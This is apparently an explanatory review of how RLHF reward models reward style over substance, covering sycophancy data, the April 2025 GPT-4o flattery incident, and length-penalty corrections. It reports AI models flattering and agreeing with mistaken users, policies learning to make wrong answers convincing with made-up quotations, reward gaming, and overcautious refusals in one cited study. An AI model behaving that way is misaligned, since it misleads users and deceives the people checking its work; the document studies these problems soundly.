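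Revel and colleagues also found evidence that human preference data can shift a reward model away from style. They compared this reward model with an earlier version that hadn't been trained on hh-rlhf. In the earlier version, an eloquent text scored 1.40 higher than an otherwise similar one, and a harmless text scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one. In the later version, eloquence added 0.81 to the score and harmlessness added 2.09. The model clearly learned something besides presentation from the labels, although being harmless isn't the same as being correct.

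### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy at each stage, starting with the human choices between 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held constant. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

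How well an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether it won, though not always the best. Even the most influential features changed an answer's chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so a reward model trained on the data could learn to favour both agreement and truth.

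Agreement is sometimes appropriate, however. An answer should agree with a user who says, correctly, that antibiotics don't cure colds. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allowed for this when they studied three preference datasets. They used a language model to label whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 answers, its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

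The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Voters on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, judge answers to their own questions.

| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
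| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. This weakens the explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. But even when raters choose sensibly, a reward model can still learn to reward agreement with users who are wrong. If most users in the data are right, "agree with the user" predicts the labels nearly as well as "agree with the user when they are right", and is easier to learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about datasets with many valid claims.

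The gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena looks more like a bias in the voters. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong may prefer the answer that takes their side. The figure fits the conjecture by Shapira's team that such bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, but the support is weak because the datasets also differ in their instructions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers. The gaps also aren't adjusted for other differences between answers, such as how much detail they contain.

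Sharma and colleagues found that the detail in an answer strongly affected the score a reward model gave it. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, selected from 4,096 attempts. They scored all three with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

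The persuasive wrong answer beat the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to the correction with an explanation, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. All three answers responded to the same mistaken user, so most of its advantage over the bare correction must have come from the correction's lack of an explanation, not from agreement. A reward model's preference for explanations is a defect only when the wrong answer has the better explanation.

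Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the correction with an explanation to the persuasive wrong answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so when they chose wrongly, it was probably because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because they wanted someone to agree with them.

Recent reward models still give too much weight to a user's view. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which each reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggested answer to the question. The table shows how often each model favoured the suggested answer.

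| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B were both trained from a language model in the Llama 3.1 8B family, but the AllenAI model favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users almost twice as often. Much of the difference must therefore come from how their developers trained them to score answers, although each model was tested on a slightly different set of questions.

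The results for trained policies are mixed, as the covariance theorem would lead us to expect. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem, and it gave increasingly favourable feedback on arguments the user liked. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must also have contributed.

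### Jargon, vagueness and lists

People may want a feature that a reward model favours, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on the same answers. They tested five features (length, lists, jargon, agreement and vagueness), with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The second rewrite served as the comparison so that both answers had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

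The researchers call a reward model miscalibrated on a pair of answers if it disagrees with most of the people. Averaged over the reward models, miscalibration was more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than chance. For lists it was only about 15%. The models preferred answers in list form 89.5% of the time, but these people usually preferred them too.

The jargon results suggest how the mistakes arise. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained any. Experts use technical terms, so jargon may accompany knowledge in ordinary data. When the researchers isolated the jargon, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for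 a reward model. The labels seem to have lost the raters' reasons. The raters had probably chosen answers for their content, and the reward models learned to favour the vocabulary that came with it.

The reward models preferred the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. Random guessing would disagree on about half, so a reward model could match people's average preference for agreement while predicting poorly when they prefer it. Language models acting as judges did worse, choosing the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with a language model may therefore introduce a bias toward agreement that the raters didn't have.

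These percentages are imprecise because there were only 100 pairs per feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues also required most of their raters to justify each choice in writing, which may have made those raters more critical of padding and jargon than the people who label training data in bulk.

Features that few readers would notice can also affect a reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues found that scores depend slightly on how closely an answer resembles the typical writing of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and writing style. When the researchers moved the correct option to a different place in a list of choices, the results varied by 2% to 28%, depending on the reward model.

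### Wrong answers that sound right

The most worrying possibility is that a policy learns to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training policies and asking people to judge their answers. In one task, the policy read a story or article, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people judged these arguments, with three minutes for each. In the other task, the policy wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one.

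Training made people approve of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The researchers also looked at questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
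| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and people found the made-up quotations and statistics more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests they wrote, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the wrong program from before training failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the official ones. The wrong program from after training passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

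Time pressure probably contributed. The judges had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so they could only check parts of them. But the time limit was the same before and after the model was trained, so time pressure alone can't explain the increase.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reported serious problems. In the question task, the reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story. It therefore had no way to check the argument against the text and could hardly reward the policy for being right. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough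 information to determine the answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

The researchers repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose either, so the missing text was not the only reason for the original result.

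This criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would normally let both models see the whole text. The study still shows that in the extreme case where a reward contains almost no information about correctness, a policy can learn to sound right, and people short of time may believe it. Policies that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

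The programming result is less open to this criticism, since passing two tests gives some information about whether a program works. But the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming policy or repeat either human study, so nobody yet knows how many wrong answers from a properly trained policy would have convinced the same judges.

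## What happened when thumbs-up data was added to ChatGPT's training?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a new version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users complained right away about unearned flattery. ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI, the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

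By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

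### How the reward changed

In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

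OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI didn't give the weights or explain how it turned clicks into a reward. But a simple sum shows how a new signal can weaken an old one without altering it:

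reward = primary score + w · thumbs score

Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. The honest answer then leads by 1 − 2w. The last column shows how the ideal policy from earlier changes the ratio of honest to flattering answers when β is 0.1.

| Weight w on thumbs | Honest answer's lead | Change in the ratio of honest to flattering answers |
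|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | multiplied by about 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | multiplied by about 400 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | multiplied by 7.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | divided by 7.4 |

Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. If the honest answer starts with a lead of 1 and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4, a developer who tests them one at a time will see the honest answer still ahead by 0.6, but all three together will put it behind by 0.2.

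### The evidence before release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Staff called the most successful candidate HH.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
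| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Long conversations, judged by experience and taste | Some said that it felt slightly off |

The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because thumbs ratings were now used in both training and testing. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would do well in both.

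OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

It isn't clear how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

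OpenAI based its decision on the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was putting test results above the experts' judgement. Whichever version of the warning is right, OpenAI received some criticism in words before the release and gave it less weight than the ratings.

### What OpenAI promised

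Across the two explanations, OpenAI said that it would:

- give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback;
- change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- add sycophancy tests to its release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good;
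- give expert testers' impressions more weight, and let some users try new versions early if they opted in;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- let users choose between several default personalities.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### How much the case proves

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no ablation comparing the model with one trained the same way but without that signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that an internal review had found the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident also presents heavier weights on user satisfaction as an established fact. The internal review may well be right, but outsiders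 can't check it.

This may not have been the first time OpenAI used thumbs data in training. Willison inferred from OpenAI's second explanation that it was, and found this surprising because the company had been collecting the data for years. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it normally used to teach its models. Willison's inference and OpenAI's description could both be true if OpenAI had used the ratings in some other way for earlier models.

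The thumbs reward also may not fully explain the sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was reportedly sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain sycophancy in March, though it could explain why the problem got worse.

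The nearest thing to the missing ablation is a study from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had received a Love, to predict whether a new answer would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

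| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Only about one answer in a thousand received a Love before the change, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million answers. It came with a 16% fall in the average helpfulness score, which was produced by a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

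The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over, and both models trained on the reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. HH had the opposite fault of prolonging conversations, so training on user reactions doesn't always produce the same habit.

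This is good evidence that a small weight on user reactions can change a model's tone and make it somewhat less helpful. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because Han and colleagues didn't report whether the models agreed more with users who were wrong. The 9.7% figure is also imprecise, since their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%. That interval treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

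In response to the second explanation, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because he doesn't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI had argued that the signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. These positions are compatible, since a developer could keep the thumbs-downs and drop the thumbs-ups.

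But people can also click thumbs-down on a correct answer that contradicts them, or on a justified refusal. Meta's reward model similarly gave some valid refusals low scores, because people seldom send hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Filtering the training data barely helped. Using a thumbs-down to choose conversations for someone to read is safer than training on it directly.

### Would written comments have given a warning?

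Asking the people in OpenAI's A/B tests to explain their ratings would have revealed the flattery only if they noticed that they liked an answer because it was agreeable.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as justified in some conversations and as unjustified in others. People told they were justified rated the answers' quality 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and they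 too preferred answers that took their side.

Participants also wrote short reflections on the AI. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, a language model checked whether each reflection described the AI as objective or unbiased. It found that 7% of reflections on the sycophantic AI did so, compared with 8% of those on the other AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some people praised the sycophantic AI for its "honest assessment". A developer who searched such comments for signs of bias might have been reassured.

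The analysis was exploratory, though, and counted only people who mentioned objectivity unprompted. It didn't count complaints about flattery, so it can't rule out a warning in the comments.

Asking people directly about their reasons seems to work better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. The neutral option matters because Cheng's team had compared only approval with disapproval, and people may simply dislike being told off.

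Those who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot got higher ratings than the neutral one for emotional support and validation but not clearly higher ratings for practical advice, a difference that a thumbs-up would not have recorded.

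Some participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for personal advice, complained that chatbots were "pandering" and "too pro-me". Others valued the validation, often because they had few people to turn to. These complaints are useful, but someone who enjoys the validation is unlikely to report it as a fault.

Comments from the A/B testers would therefore probably have helped only if OpenAI had asked what people liked and someone had checked the replies for signs that flattery had swayed them. Even then, the comments would have revealed the users' bias without removing it, because the problem seems to come at least partly from the users' judgement itself, not just from the reasons the label leaves out.

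### What developers have done since

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to push back against delusional thinking, but some users found it colder. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has also let users choose personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

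At Meta, Han and colleagues recommended using their reward model to screen new versions of the chatbot before release. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from users. They warned that using it alone would put too much weight on a positive tone, and that developers should also check helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. For training, they suggested counting the Love reward only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores, so that a needless goodbye would not raise the score.

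*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models on two measures, but the problem remains. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would agree with the user half the time. With no special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions.

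They also wrote system prompts that made the model either more objective or more sycophantic, and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. The accuracy figures below come from a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings from users |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
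| No special instructions | 59.6% | Higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the default |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default |

The average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the default. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it, because the prompts changed both. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences between the other three versions. A developer who relied on these ratings would still have rejected the most accurate version, and would have had no clear reason to prefer the default to the version that nearly always ended up with a wrong answer under pressure.

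## Does correcting the reward for style bring substance back?

If a reward model overvalues length or warmth, the obvious repair is to keep the single number and subtract the unwanted feature:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ · f(y)

Here f(y) measures the feature in answer y, such as its length in tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The correction adds information missing from the labels, which is the developer's knowledge that annotators didn't want length for its own sake. That information is only about what the reward shouldn't count, not about which answers are correct.

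The earlier reward model gave 0.5 for correctness and 1.5 for warmth, although raters valued them equally. With β at 1, training made 82% of answers warm and 8% correct. Subtracting 1.5 from the reward of every warm answer returns the share of warm answers to its original 50%, but still only 8% are correct, because the two traits were independent. The correction helps if the developer then trains harder. Lowering β to 0.27 makes 25% of answers correct, and the policy ends up no further from its starting point than in the uncorrected run with β at 1. Reaching 25% with the uncorrected reward would take about four times that divergence and make nearly every answer warm.

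Correcting the reward for style can bring substance back indirectly, as long as the reward model still gives higher scores for substance and the correction doesn't also penalize substance.

### Penalties for length, verbosity and agreement

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token, whatever the token contributes. In the medicines example, suppose the warning raises an answer's reward by 1 and takes 25 tokens. A penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens subtracts 0.5 for the warning, so including it still raises the total reward. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens subtracts 2, so training removes the warning.

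Fein and colleagues measured verbosity inside the reward model instead of counting tokens. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over padded correct answers to maths problems, and again over concise correct answers to the same problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly stands for verbosity. They then removed it:

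new h = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h is how far the answer extends in that direction, and α = 1 removes all of it. If the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum w · h, the new score is r − α(p · h)(w · p), so this method, called a probe, also subtracts a term from the original score.

On a benchmark of mixed tasks, the probe cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given padded answers lower scores even when they were correct, the probe raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

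A similar probe reduced the reward models' dislike of hedging. Afterwards, they tended to prefer direct answers on questions where they could identify the correct answer and hedged ones where they couldn't. But a correction can go too far, as it did for one of two models tested with labels of low, medium or high confidence. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, completely removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation between the label the model favoured and whether it identified the correct answer, from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model's preferences about confidence contained real information. Removing half as much left the correlation at 0.35.

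The probe failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement mathematically. They looked for a policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting model but otherwise as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF. The solution subtracts λ from answers that agree with a mistaken user, where, in the earlier notation,

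λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−λ/β). This factor equals m₀/m₁, so it exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. The penalty doesn't change the relative probability of two answers that both correct the user, so training still favours the better corrections.

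In an earlier example, half of the starting answers agreed and scored 1. The other half were corrections, of which 5% scored 3 and the rest scored 0. With β at 1, the formula gives a penalty of 0.33 for agreement, which reduces agreement from 58% to its original 50% and raises excellent corrections from 21% to 26% of all answers. Subtracting the full 0.85 gap between the two average scores would penalise agreement more than necessary.

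The penalty is hard to apply in practice because a developer needs a detector that recognises both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues note that agreement can be implicit or come through selective framing, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They haven't trained a model with the penalty. Even if it works, it only stops sycophancy from increasing, so a model that flattered users before RLHF would still flatter them afterwards.

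### Shorter answers, more mistakes

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a length penalty works. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and used four random seeds at each strength.

They then gave the models multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and quiz questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer in their own words. The models also stated the probability that each quiz answer was right. The last row of the table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong when the user asked, in effect, "Are you sure?"

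| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Stated confidence is the average probability that the model gave to its own answers.

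The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points at the higher strength, and stated confidence rose by 4 points. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting values, so the penalty, not RLHF itself, caused the harm.

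Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: a correction for one feature shifts training onto another, and the answers get no better or get worse. They argue that reward models favour confident wording and that hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty gives the policy a second reason to drop its hedges. The covariance theorem points the same way. For a small increase in λ, the average of any other trait g changes by about

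−(increase in λ) · Cov(g, f)/β

where the covariance is over the policy's current answers. If longer answers contain more hedging, penalising length reduces hedging. If longer answers are more often correct, it reduces correctness as well.

The evidence that the policy shifted towards confidence is weaker than the evidence that it lost accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the policy was getting more of its reward from confidence, and rewarding confident wording doesn't obviously explain why the model got more questions wrong. They also didn't check whether the penalised model declined to answer more often, though they think this is unlikely.

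The strength of the penalty also matters. RLHF had lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, partly because training capped them at 256. The penalty of 4 roughly undid that increase, and the fall in accuracy was within the margin of error. Only the penalty of 8, which pushed answers well below their original length, clearly reduced accuracy. Even at that penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, most of that width must come from differences between the four seeds.

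A penalty can achieve its aim and still damage something that the usual checks miss. This experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it can't show how often this happens or whether larger models are equally vulnerable. Lamparth and colleagues also cite another team that trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a similar penalty. Answer quality still declined late in training, this time with overcautious refusals, but that team showed the refusals only through examples.

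### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the shift

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking whether it still picks the better ones and whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of test can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

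An example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose a reward adds up length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the developer subtracts length. The three traits are unrelated in the test set, so the corrected scores there have no correlation with length and depend on confidence and quality exactly as before. The developer then trains four starting models with the corrected reward at β = 1. The models differ only in how length relates to the other traits in their own answers. The last two columns compare training on the corrected reward with training on the original.

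| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The test set gives identical results in all four cases, but quality rises in two and falls in two. Adding questions or features to the test wouldn't show which will happen, because that depends on correlations in the policy's answers.

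The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do come from that model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what training will do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

Tests that measure only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as halving β. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can make training stronger or weaker without affecting ranking accuracy.

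Lamparth and colleagues recommend briefly training a policy with each of the original and corrected rewards, or using each reward to select the best of many answers, and then comparing the results. Developers should measure quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy, and try at least two unrelated starting models. If a correction fails, they should also try weaker versions of it. If a weaker version improves quality, the full-strength correction was too strong. If none does, the feature it targeted probably carried something useful.

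This advice is sound but hard to follow, because it requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model. Developers train reward models for open-ended questions because they lack such a measure. The comparison also can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

The researchers tried part of this procedure on two published corrections, using five reward models to choose among 64 answers to each prompt. One correction estimates the usual reward for each length and subtracts it. When answers to all prompts were pooled, this cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The selected answers got worse for two reward models, better for two and were about the same for one. These differences were all under two percentage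 points, though accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model.

The other correction, the length probe, did better. It reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.04 and improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that came from the older DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four recent models, whose original bias was mild, changed by 0.2 points or less. Correcting for length therefore recovered some correctness, but almost only where the original bias was severe.

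Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting rewards. In five, including the works behind the two corrections they had retested, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better answers but hadn't measured enough other features to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 didn't isolate how the correction affected the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policy.

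This doesn't mean that the corrections failed. In one of the 12 more favourable works, people preferred the corrected policy's answers 57% of the time, and those answers were shorter. The review shows a gap in the evidence, and the five failures show that it matters. In one of them, Singhal's team balanced their training data so that longer answers didn't win more often. The reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length.

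### Discarding information on purpose

Some researchers have taken the opposite approach to lost information and made the reward model discard more. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an information bottleneck, a layer that limits how much the reward model can use from each answer. The model compresses the answer into a short list of numbers, adds random noise and computes the score from the result. Training rewards the model for correctly predicting the annotators' choices and penalizes it for the information it lets through, so it keeps a detail only if the detail improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

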